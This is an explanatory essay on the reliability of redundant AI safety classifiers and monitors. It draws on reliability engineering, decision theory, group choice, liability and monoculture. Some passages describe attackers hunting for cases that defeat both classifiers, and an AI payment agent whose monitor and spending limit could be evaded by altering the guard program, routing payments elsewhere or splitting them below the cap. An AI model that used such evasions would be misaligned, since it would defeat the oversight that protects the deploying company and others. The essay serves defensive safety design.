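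Using several programs avoids this problem only if their developers can show that the programs fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent programs would fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never establish independence for very reliable programs, though they can refute it.

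Butler and Finelli's figures are less discouraging for a classifier than for flight software, because a company can run test requests quickly and on many computers at once. They calculate that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. The company can run three million tests, but it is harder to get three million realistic harmful requests, and somebody has to confirm that each one is harmful. Real traffic does not solve this, because the company gets no alert when both classifiers miss a request.

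### When the cases change

A test measures how two systems fail on the cases in the test. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability always belongs to a particular environment, and that a test predicts later performance only if it selects cases in the same way as real use does. This applies to dependence too. Suppose two systems face three kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Share of test cases | System A fails | System B fails |
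|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under half | 10% of the time | never |
| 2 | just under half | never | 10% of the time |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | always | always |

Each system fails on about 5% of test cases, and both fail on 0.01%, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. In 1,200 tests, the company would have an 89% chance of seeing no joint failure. If kind 3 later grew to 1% of cases, both systems would fail on 1% of cases, nearly three times the rate then expected under independence. The dependence between their failures would have gone from strongly negative to positive, even though neither system had changed.

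Someone searching for a case that defeats both systems makes this worse, because they need to find a kind 3 case only once and can then repeat it. Random guessing can be enough. The 3/r formula gives the number of random tries needed for a 95% chance of finding a joint failure, so if the rate is one in a million, three million tries will probably reveal one. Searchers who learn from their failures should need fewer. A clean test result is therefore reassuring mainly when searchers can make far fewer attempts than the company did.

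### Assuming the worst or using a best estimate

If the company knows only that each classifier misses 5% of requests, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. A company that plans for the worst will assume 5%, which means assuming that the backup catches nothing the first classifier misses. It will also rank candidate backups badly, placing a near copy that misses 4.5% of requests above a complementary model that misses 5%, because the worst possible joint rate is the lower of the two individual rates.

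The range of possible joint failure rates can be very wide when the individual systems rarely fail. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that vote once a second and each fail on one run in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that the vote goes wrong in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability could be as high as about one in 100.

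The company can still use worst-case reasoning to decide what evidence to collect. At 95% confidence, 300 tests without a joint miss lower the worst case from 0.05 to 0.01, and 1,200 lower it to 0.0025. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* develops a related approach for pairs of separately developed programs. The approach starts with a cautious estimate of their joint failure rate and revises it as the pair handles more cases without failing.

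Partial knowledge of which cases are hard can also help. Bishop and Strigini study how to use it in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*. For example, suppose one development method produces systems that fail on 5% of cases on average, and no more than a fifth of those systems fail on any one case. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, where a case's difficulty is the share of systems that fail on it, the average squared difficulty is then at most 0.2 × 0.05, so a pair of systems fails together on at most 1% of cases on average.

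A critic of worst-case reasoning can reply that the company usually knows something about the overlap, even if it has no measurement. *Correlation Misperception in Choice* models a person who gives a probability to each possible joint distribution and then maximises expected utility. The company might do this for two candidates:

| Overlap with the present classifier | Joint miss rate | Probability for the near copy | Probability for the complementary model |
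|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Partial | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Average joint miss rate** | | **0.046** | **0.015** |

The probabilities are guesses, but the ranking does not depend much on them. Suppose the company thought that the complementary model either shared all the present classifier's misses or failed independently of it. The near copy would be the better choice only if the company considered total overlap more than about 92% likely. Ordinary evidence about how the two models work could justify a lower probability.

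A best estimate is much less reliable for deciding whether the pair is safe enough to deploy. Two-thirds of the 0.015 comes from the guessed 20% chance of total overlap. If the overlap is total, 10,000 harmful requests will produce about 500 joint misses instead of the expected 150, so a risk-averse company should also consider that outcome. Such guesses can be badly wrong. *Correlation Misperception in Choice* opens with Michael Lewis's account of traders who treated risky mortgage bonds as 30% correlated, when in a crisis the bonds all collapsed together.

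Doubt also reduces the advantage of antimonotonic failures over independent ones. Suppose one candidate appears independent of the present classifier and another appears antimonotonic, but each has a 10% chance of sharing all the classifier's misses because of an undiscovered weakness. The average joint miss rates are then 0.00725 and 0.005. The antimonotonic candidate is still better, but most of the remaining risk comes from the possible weakness, so the company would gain more by looking for it than by switching candidates.

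### Diversification without known probabilities

Some people are unwilling to rely on an average of guesses. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and someone who dislikes it is ambiguity averse. *Ambiguous correlation* (2019) reports experimental evidence that people can be unsure how several random events are related, which it treats as a separate kind of ambiguity. *Correlation Concern* (2021) argues that worrying about not understanding such relationships can change people's choices. The company could easily be in this position, with good measurements of each classifier's miss rate but none of how often the classifiers miss the same cases.

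The theorems that link mixing to risk aversion do not apply directly here, because He and colleagues assume law invariance, meaning indifference between risks with the same distribution. Without known probabilities, we cannot tell which risks have the same distribution, so we cannot carry out the proof, which pairs a risk with its mirror image.

Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler developed in the 1980s, is a rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown. It gives each event a weight, from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one. An event's weight must be at least as high as that of any narrower event it includes, but unlike probabilities, the weights of an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. To value an option, a person follows the dual-utility formula, starting with the lowest payoff and adding each increase from one payoff to the next, but multiplies each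 increase by the weight of the event that they get at least the higher payoff.

Suppose one of four new styles of attack is about to spread, and the company has no idea which. System A withstands styles 1 and 2, system B withstands 3 and 4, and system C withstands 2 and 3. The company gains 10 if all its work is protected and 5 if half is. It gives a weight of 0 to any single style, 0.3 to any two and 0.4 to any three:

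| Arrangement | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Half A, half B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half A, half C | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Each system alone pays 10 under two styles, so it is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3. Dividing the work between A and C pays at least 5 under three styles, which is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the extra 5 under style 2 has no weight. If the company knew that the four styles were equally likely and valued money linearly, every arrangement would be worth 5, so its preference for dividing the work between A and B, which have antimonotonic payoffs, comes only from ambiguity. The company would rather use A alone than combine it with C, although A and C would fail independently if the styles were equally likely.

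This company is therefore not fully ambiguity averse, since in this theory ambiguity aversion means liking every mixture of equally good options. Aouani and colleagues first proved that liking only antimonotonic mixtures is a strictly weaker condition, for payoffs in money, and Principi and colleagues extended the result to other outcomes. A person likes all antimonotonic mixtures exactly when, for any events E and F that cannot both happen, the weights W satisfy

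W(E) ≤ W(E or F) − W(F) ≤ 1 − W(not E)

This is the earlier condition on dual utility with events in place of probabilities. The company's weights satisfy it.

A similar-sounding condition is much stronger. The independence axiom requires that if a person finds an uncertain option and a certain payment equally good, they still do after mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion. Schmeidler imposed this only for comonotonic mixtures and obtained Choquet expected utility. Principi and colleagues, who at first expected to reach the same theory, imposed it only for antimonotonic mixtures. They proved that anyone who satisfies this condition and some standard assumptions must maximise ordinary expected utility with their own probabilities.

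In the example, system A is worth the same to the company as a certain 3. Combining half of A with half of B gives a certain 5. Combining half of the certain 3 with half of B gives 1.5 under styles 1 and 2 and 6.5 under styles 3 and 4, which is worth 1.5 + 5 × 0.3, or 3. The company prefers the combination with A because B offsets A's failures, whereas a certain payment has no failures to offset. This preference violates the axiom. To satisfy the axiom in this case, the weights of "styles 1 or 2" and "styles 3 or 4" would have to add up to 1, as probabilities do. A deployer who accepts the axiom for offsetting systems therefore cannot also value the offsetting as protection against ambiguity.

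The company can choose a backup in this example without either result. Backing up A with B protects the company against all four styles, while backing it up with C leaves the company exposed to style 4. Anyone who prefers less harm will choose B, whatever weights or probabilities they use. But the choice would depend on the weights if one candidate left the company exposed to style 3 and the other to style 4.

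The theory also assumes that the company knows which styles each system withstands, but in practice it often does not. The company could represent this uncertainty by adding states, such as one in which A and B share a weakness. The two systems would still be antimonotonic, because they never both work, but dividing the work between them would no longer guarantee a payoff of 5. Choquet expected utility can represent caution about this possibility, but the company would still need evidence about where the systems fail.

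### A simple backup that may be perfect

Engineers can also choose a backup so simple that it may have no failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them worked on assessing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The second does much less and does not depend on software.

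Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen case, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one case on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

probability of joint failure ≤ pA × pB

Both systems can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. The proof rests on the conservative assumption that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The probability that the complex system fails can be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, because whether a system is perfect does not vary from case to case. Once these two probabilities are fixed, learning that the complex system has failed on a hard case does not change the probability that the simple one is perfect. If both systems were instead described by ordinary failure rates, learning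 of that failure would make a failure of the simple one more likely.

The bound also helps against an attacker who searches for weaknesses. The attacker might find cases on which the complex system always fails, raising pA to 1, but the bound would still be pB, because no choice of cases can make a perfect system fail.

In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and doubts about one may be linked to doubts about the other. If the complex system fails in testing, for example, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some shared problem defeats both:

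probability of joint failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for pA and 0.01 for pB as plausible values for a well-designed pair, which gives a total of about 0.00002. If pA and pB were both 0.0001, the total would fall only to about 0.00001, because C would account for nearly all of it.

They also describe a method that doesn't assume the doubts are unrelated. Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below one in 100 million, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%. The method puts no limit on how high the rate could be in the other 15%. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address the remaining problem of linked doubts for a simple system that is "quasi-perfect" instead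 of perfect.

The complementary classifier cannot fill this role. It already misses 10 kinds of request, so pB is 1 and adding the classifier does not lower the bound. The same would be true of any trained classifier once testers found one miss. Even without a known miss, developers would struggle to prove that a classifier catches every harmful request, because they have no precise definition of a harmful request.

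The approach suits AI systems better where a short rule can prevent the harm. Suppose an AI agent makes payments for a company and a trained monitor checks its work. The company could add a small program that blocks any payment above $1,000 until a person approves it. Developers could state this rule exactly, prove that the code follows it, and run many tests. They would also have to prevent the agent from changing the program or paying by another route, and minimize the equipment that the program shares with the monitor.

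The program could also block legitimate payments. Littlewood and Rushby count such false alarms separately, and their bound covers only missed dangers.

The hardest part may be choosing the right rule. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands, and a separate low-fuel alarm had no effect because the designers had allowed it to count only if both control computers had failed. A proof that every component followed its specification would not have prevented this. The payment program could likewise apply its rule perfectly and still let the agent send twenty fraudulent payments of $900. A daily limit on total payments would stop that, but only if the company thought to add one, so C should include the chance that the company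 has overlooked something similar.

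## Whether an organisation has a single preference over risks

A company that knew exactly how often its classifiers fail together would still have to choose between them, and several people usually take part in that choice. Premise 4 is that the deploying organisation has the kind of preference the theory describes. For He and colleagues' theorem on antimonotonic risks, this means the organisation must rank risks transitively, be indifferent between risks with the same distribution (law invariance), and meet a mild continuity condition. Groups of reasonable people can fail the first two requirements even when every member meets them.

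### When a group acts like one person

Premise 4 is most plausible for groups that divide a shared risk efficiently, so that no other division would help one member without hurting another. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, found that insurers will not in general reach such a division by trading risks at market prices, so they have to negotiate. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, asked when a group that shares a payoff can choose among risks as if it were one person.

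Whether an organisation has a single preference over risks depends on its members' risk tolerances. A person's risk tolerance is roughly the amount r at which they are indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that wins them r or loses them half of r. If their utility from wealth x is exponential, −e^(−x/r), their risk tolerance stays the same however rich they become.

Suppose two partners have exponential utility functions, with risk tolerances of $1 million and $3 million, and agree on all probabilities. An efficient division gives the first partner a quarter of every gain or loss and the second three quarters, apart from a fixed payment between them. The partners then choose among risks exactly as one person with a risk tolerance of $4 million would.

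A risk premium is the expected value that someone would give up to get rid of a risk. For small risks, it is about the variance divided by twice the tolerance. Here are the premiums for a risk with a standard deviation of $200,000:

| Who bears the risk | Combined tolerance | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| First partner | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Second partner | $3 million | $6,667 |
| Both | $4 million | $5,000 |
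| Both, plus 6 partners like the first | $10 million | $2,000 |
| Both, plus 96 partners like the first | $100 million | $200 |

If the first two partners took half the risk each, their premiums would be $5,000 and $1,667, so sharing would save nothing compared with leaving the whole risk to the second partner. They would also disagree about which risks to take. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, shows that an owner wants the firm to act with a tolerance equal to the owner's own tolerance divided by their share. With equal shares, the partners would want tolerances of $2 million and $6 million, but both would want $4 million if the first held a quarter and the second held three quarters.

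According to *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022), a group acts like one expected-utility maximiser if its members agree on the probabilities and divide the payoff efficiently, but its attitude to risk may depend on which efficient division they choose. That dependence disappears only if the members' risk tolerances all change with wealth at the same rate, which is zero for exponential utility. *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues, 1986) shows that for other utility functions, the sum of the members' risk tolerances still approximates the group's tolerance, provided that the members have the same beliefs.

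Members who disagree about probabilities can still act as a single individual if they all have exponential utility and bet against each other on the points in dispute. If one of two members thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that two classifiers share a weakness, and the other, who is more risk-tolerant, thinks the chance is 1 in 17, the group may act as if the chance were 1 in 9. Its odds of 1 to 8 are a geometric average of the members' odds, with three quarters of the weight on the more risk-tolerant member. Wilson had already found in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) that, in one special case, explicit formulas combine the members' risk preferences and probabilities into those of a single individual.

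With other utility functions, such bets can prevent the group from acting as one person. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example in which two members have different beliefs, and one has logarithmic utility and the other square-root utility. The second member is more tolerant of risk and, because of the bets, holds a larger share of the payoff in some states than in others. The group's risk tolerance therefore changes from state to state, which cannot happen if it has a single utility function for money. Wilson had concluded that groups with differing beliefs act as one person only if each member's share is linear in the total payoff. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

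The teams inside an AI company do not divide risks in this way. When a classifier fails, the safety team may lose its reputation and the sales team may lose its customers, and neither can transfer part of its loss to the other. Syndicate theory describes the company's shareholders better, since each holds a fraction of its gains and losses.

But shareholders have little reason to pay for antimonotonic failures. Smith describes a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who owns $10,000 of stock in a company worth $10 billion. This person owns a millionth of the company, so would want it to act with a risk tolerance of $100 billion. Suppose the company divides its screening between two classifiers, each with a 5% chance of failing on a new trick, and would lose $25 million if one failed and $50 million if both did. Making the failures antimonotonic instead of independent would reduce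 the variance of the loss without changing its mean, but this shareholder would want the company to pay only about $16 for the change.

A manager with all their wealth in the company and a risk tolerance of a sixth of that wealth would want the company to pay about $940. Smith argues that managers should set such personal stakes aside because they have a legal duty to act in the shareholders' interest. The calculation assumes that the company's risks are unrelated to the shareholders' other risks. If many companies relied on the same AI models, one trick could damage much of a shareholder's portfolio, and preventing joint failures would be worth more.

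### How majority voting can produce a cycle

A company might instead let its teams vote. Suppose three teams rank a single classifier, a pair that fails independently, and a diverse pair whose failures never coincide:

| Team | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | diverse pair | independent pair | single model |
| Finance | single model | diverse pair | independent pair |
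| Operations | independent pair | single model | diverse pair |

Each ranking is reasonable. The safety team wants as few joint failures as possible. The finance team doubts that a second model is worth its price, but if the company buys one, finance wants whichever prevents more losses. The operations team would like a second model from a familiar maker, but would rather have none than maintain an unusual one.

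The safety and finance teams prefer the diverse pair to the independent pair. Safety and operations prefer the independent pair to the single model. Finance and operations prefer the single model to the diverse pair. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the company has no transitive ranking, although each team has one.

If the company holds two votes and drops the loser of the first, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the result. For example, if the teams first compare the two pairs, the diverse pair wins and then loses to the single model.

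Cycles like this undermine the theorem on antimonotonic risks, because its proof links a chain of comparisons by transitivity. Imagine a committee whose three members each want the best chance of reaching a target payoff. Their targets are 0.75, 1.5 and 3. They compare a risk with the first two mixtures that He and colleagues' method makes from it, all with a mean of 1:

| Option | Chance of at least 0.75 | Chance of at least 1.5 | Chance of at least 3 |
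|---|---|---|---|
| Original risk | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First mixture | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Second mixture | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The members with targets of 0.75 and 1.5 vote for the first mixture over the original risk. The members with targets of 0.75 and 3 then vote for the second mixture over the first. The member with a target of 3 cannot reach it with either mixture, and so prefers the one that always pays something. But the members with targets of 1.5 and 3 prefer the original risk to a certain payment of 1, which gives them no chance of reaching their targets. The committee therefore approves both steps towards the certain payment but prefers the original risk to the payment itself, so it is not weakly risk averse.

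### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Unanimous votes seem safer than majority votes, but people can agree on a decision while disagreeing about everything that supports it. Suppose two directors are considering a second classifier. The safety director wants it to catch what the first one misses. The sales director wants to tell customers that the company uses two classifiers, but fears that a second one with different errors would block many more harmless requests. Their utilities for buying it, compared with 0 for not buying it, are:

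| | The two rarely fail together | The two usually fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Safety director | 2 | −5 |
| Sales director | −5 | 2 |

The safety director is 90% sure that the two classifiers rarely fail together, while the sales director is 90% sure that they usually do. Buying gives each director a utility of 2 if that director is right and −5 if wrong. Each director's expected utility is therefore 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5, or 1.3, so both vote in favour. But one will be right and the other wrong, so the average of their utilities is −1.5 in either case. If the company gives the directors' utilities equal weight, it should reject the purchase whatever probability it assigns to the classifiers rarely failing together.

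Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. Mongin imagines a country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour, some because they expect it to end their traditional way of life and the rest because they expect it not to. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two men who agree to a duel because each is confident of winning. The men would not fight if they had similar beliefs. The directors are in the same position, since no single probability would lead both to approve the purchase. The safety director would approve only if the chance that the classifiers rarely fail together were above 5/7, and the sales director only if it were below 2/7.

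Under the Pareto principle, a group should prefer one option to another if all its members do. In 1955, John Harsanyi used a version of this principle to prove that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all maximise expected utility and the group is indifferent whenever every member is. Gilboa and colleagues point out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone assigns the same probabilities to each option's outcomes. The two directors assign different probabilities, so the company cannot use the theorem to combine their preferences.

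Theorists have shown that no satisfactory general method exists for combining members' beliefs and values into a group preference. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that derive the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values. If such a procedure also respects unanimous beliefs and the Pareto principle, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped the requirement of separate aggregation but required the group to satisfy the same axioms of rational choice as its members. Under some technical conditions, this too leads to dictatorship. If the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and nobody opposes, which is a stronger Pareto principle, no method meets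 all the conditions.

To see why, suppose that some proposals matter only to the safety director. Under the stronger principle, the company must judge these proposals as the safety director would, with a 90% probability that the classifiers rarely fail together. For proposals that matter only to the sales director, it must use the sales director's 10%. An expected-utility maximiser has only one probability for each event, so the company cannot do both. Under the weaker principle, it can avoid the contradiction by taking one director's side.

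The two partners in the syndicate avoided this problem by betting with each other, which aligned their preferences over projects. The group's probability also depended on their risk tolerances, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser require it to depend only on the members' beliefs.

Gilboa and colleagues propose to restrict the Pareto principle to options for which the members agree on all the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group's utility and probability are then each a weighted sum of the members' own. With equal weights, the company would put the chance that the classifiers rarely fail together at 50%, and it could reject the purchase that both directors want. To follow this rule, the company would have to ask its directors for their estimates of joint failure as well as their votes.

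Averaging estimates can still give a badly wrong answer if the directors have seen different evidence. Mongin shows this with an example about drawing balls from an urn, and a similar example can be given for classifiers. Suppose each of two classifiers has a 5% chance of missing a new kind of request, independently of the other. One director privately learns that the first classifier misses it, and another learns that the second does. Each reports a 5% chance that both classifiers miss it, so the average is 5%. But anyone who had both directors' evidence would conclude that both classifiers miss the request. The directors should therefore share their evidence before the company combines their estimates.

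### Caring about who chose the system

Law invariance may be the hardest requirement for an organisation to meet. Suppose a company can use a classifier that its board approved years ago or one that the safety director chose last month. Either would lose the company $50,000 in one case in ten. The decision maker described by He and colleagues would be indifferent, but the safety director might not be, because people would blame the director if the new classifier failed and nobody in particular if the old one did. If blame affects the company's choices, the method of pairing a risk with its mirror image no longer works, because the two may not be equally good.

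A defender of premise 4 could count blame as part of the loss. If the blame is as bad as losing another $20,000, a failure of the new classifier counts as a $70,000 loss, and the two risks no longer have the same distribution. This restores law invariance but creates a problem for mixtures, because dividing the work between the classifiers halves the financial loss when only the new one fails but may not halve the blame. The director might take all the blame for a failure half the size, or escape it because responsibility is unclear. In either case, the company does not receive the weighted average of the two original payoffs that the theorem concerns.

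### Policies that leave some options unranked

The theorem's conditions are easier for an organisation to meet in other respects. He and colleagues do not assume that the decision maker maximises expected utility or can compare every pair of risks. In one of their examples, a policy ranks one risk at least as high as another only if its mean is at least as high and its variance is no higher. This policy is transitive and strongly risk averse, but it cannot rank a risk with a higher mean against one with a lower variance.

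A company with this policy that divides its work between two equally reliable classifiers would choose antimonotonic failures over independent ones at the same price, because the mean loss is the same and the variance is lower. If the antimonotonic pair cost even slightly more, its mean payoff would be lower, and the policy would not rank the two pairs. So a company can satisfy the theorem and still not know whether to pay anything extra for antimonotonic failures.

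The company could also arrive at an incomplete policy by combining its teams' rankings, counting one option as at least as good as another only if every team does. If each team's ranking is transitive, continuous and law invariant, so is the company's. The company will then like mixing antimonotonic risks with the same distribution exactly when every team does, so if even one team likes gambling, the company lacks the preference that premise 1 describes.

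A unanimity rule also leaves many choices undecided. In the voting example, the safety, finance and operations teams do not all agree on how any two of the three options compare. Smith sets unanimity rules aside because a firm has to be able to make decisions. Pratt and Zeckhauser study groups that depart from the status quo only if every member consents. Under that rule, a company that already had a single model would keep it, and one that already had the independent pair would keep the pair, even if the two companies' teams had identical views. However, if the two pairs cost the same and were equally easy to maintain, all three teams would probably choose the one with fewer joint failures. Unanimity is therefore enough for the simpler argument for a diverse backup, which relies only on wanting less harm.

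### Written policies and accountable officers

A company can try to create a single preference by writing one down. Some decision analysts advise senior executives to declare a utility function for the whole firm, perhaps in its charter. Employees and shareholders then accept this function when they join or invest. Smith notes that managers in the same firm often have very different attitudes to risk, so one may reject an investment that others would accept. A common utility function prevents this. It also makes the company's ranking of options transitive, because each option receives one score. The ranking is also law invariant if the score depends only on the probability distribution of losses.

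Some written policies, however, produce the same kind of cycle as voting. Suppose a company's rule is to choose the pair of classifiers with the lower joint miss rate, unless the rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, in which case it chooses the cheaper pair. Three pairs have joint miss rates of 0.01%, 0.08% and 0.15%, and pairs with lower rates cost more. Under this rule, the company chooses the second pair over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third.

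An organisation with an agreed utility function must also decide whose probabilities to use. It can give that decision to a single accountable officer, which is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the officer becomes a dictator over beliefs. But an officer who is personally accountable for failures has a strong reason to care which system failed and who chose it, so accountability can restore transitivity while weakening law invariance. An officer who must apply a published utility function and record the evidence for each estimate of joint failure would have less room to protect their reputation.

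With both in place, premise 4 could be approximately true. Premise 1 would then depend on the utility function the company had adopted, since the premise holds for an expected-utility maximiser only if that function is concave. The function would also cover only the losses the company counts as its own, and a company cannot lose more than it owns.

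## Who bears the loss and how people react to a second safeguard

Suppose an AI company owns 10, in millions of dollars, and uses one model for all its work. With probability 0.05 the model fails and causes a loss of 100, mostly to people outside the company. Even if the law makes the company pay for all the harm it causes, the owners have limited liability, so they can lose only the 10. They may then rank AI systems differently from everyone else:

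| Arrangement | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Expected loss in total | Expected loss to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Work divided, independent failures | 0.0975 | 50 or 100 | 5 | 0.975 |
| Work divided, antimonotonic failures | 0.10 | 50 | 5 | 1.0 |
| One model with an independent backup | 0.0025 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

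Dividing the work between two antimonotonic models halves the size of the loss but doubles the chance of one. The owners gain nothing from the smaller loss, because a loss of 50 bankrupts the company just as a loss of 100 does. Either model's failure would therefore bankrupt the company, so the owners prefer the single model however risk averse they are.

These owners could satisfy premise 1 and still choose the single model. A true mixture would cost them 5 with probability 0.10, which a risk-averse owner would like at least as much as losing 10 with probability 0.05. But the owners never face that mixture, because limited liability caps the loss after the two models' losses are combined. The conflict shrinks as the company's assets grow. If it owned 80, the owners' expected loss would be 4 with one model and 5 with two. If it owned 100, their expected loss would be 5 either way.

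A backup reduces the total expected loss by 4.75 and the owners' expected loss by 0.475, so both the owners and everyone else would welcome a free one. If the backup cost 1, it would still be well worth buying for society as a whole, but the owners would spend more on it than they saved.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people may take too little care and may take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

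The problem already affects some sellers of AI services. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, because early-stage companies with little money often provide them. These companies also frequently limit their liability by contract, and the limit can be lower than the value of their assets.

Companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause do not always take too little care. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that some risk-averse parties who could not pay in full spend more on care than some who could. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* adds that parties who could not pay in full can spend more than society would want on precautions that reduce the probability of harm, as a backup does, but not on those that only reduce its size. Suppose a company with assets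 of 10 has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 12, and a backup would halve that chance. The backup saves 5.4 in expected harm, but risk-neutral owners would pay up to about 8.2 for it, because without it they would probably lose that money anyway. When failures are rare and the possible harm is far larger than the company's assets, as in the table, the owners spend too little.

### Whether liability rules and insurance can correct the incentive

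Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less than due care. If courts decided that due care required a backup, a company with one would owe nothing even if both systems failed. In the example, buying the backup would then save the owners 0.5 instead of 0.475, still far below the 4.75 that society saves.

Insurance could give the company a stronger reason to add the backup. If the table's probabilities were annual, a policy covering the full loss of 100 would cost at least 5 a year, or 0.25 with the backup. An insured company would therefore save 4.75 by adding the backup, the same amount that society saves. But the owners have little reason to buy the policy, since nine-tenths of the cost would pay for harm they would not otherwise bear. Shavell proves that risk-neutral owners in this position never buy cover, and that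 risk-averse ones buy it only if the company's assets are above some critical level. For owners whose utility is the square root of their wealth, that level is about 51.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns the most advanced AI systems, concludes that governments would have to make such insurance compulsory. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies behave differently when they cannot pay for the harm they cause, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes. Shavell (2005) also considers requiring a minimum level of assets. A company required to hold assets of 100 would bear the whole loss, but the rule could exclude small companies that operate safely.

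Compulsory insurance gives the company a reason to choose a good backup only if the insurer can recognise one. Shavell warns that insurance can make people less careful when insurers cannot observe how careful they are. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI liability insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with lower premiums for specific safety practices. If an insurer gave a discount for having two classifiers without testing how often they fail together, a near copy of the first would earn the same discount as one that fails on different cases, and the company would buy whichever was cheaper.

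### When many companies choose the same model

Even owners who paid for all the harm their company caused could overlook how its choice of model affects other companies. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study this problem in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They borrow the word "monoculture" from farming, where it means planting a single crop, to describe many decision makers relying on the same algorithm.

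In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the statistical models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of a firm's hire, in thousands of dollars, is:

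| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| **Firm uses the shared algorithm** | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 123.6, compared with 124.1 when both use their own rankings. If the shared algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate rankings, the second firm makes its own assessment of the remaining candidates, so the best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.7% when both firms use the algorithm.

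Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the firms' own rankings are, under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. These conditions often, but not always, hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates it helps.

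The losses in their examples are small, but they left open how large the loss could be. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 from the shared algorithm and would get 0.552 from separate rankings. In another example the loss is about 4%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) find that firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half of the best possible total, if every source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

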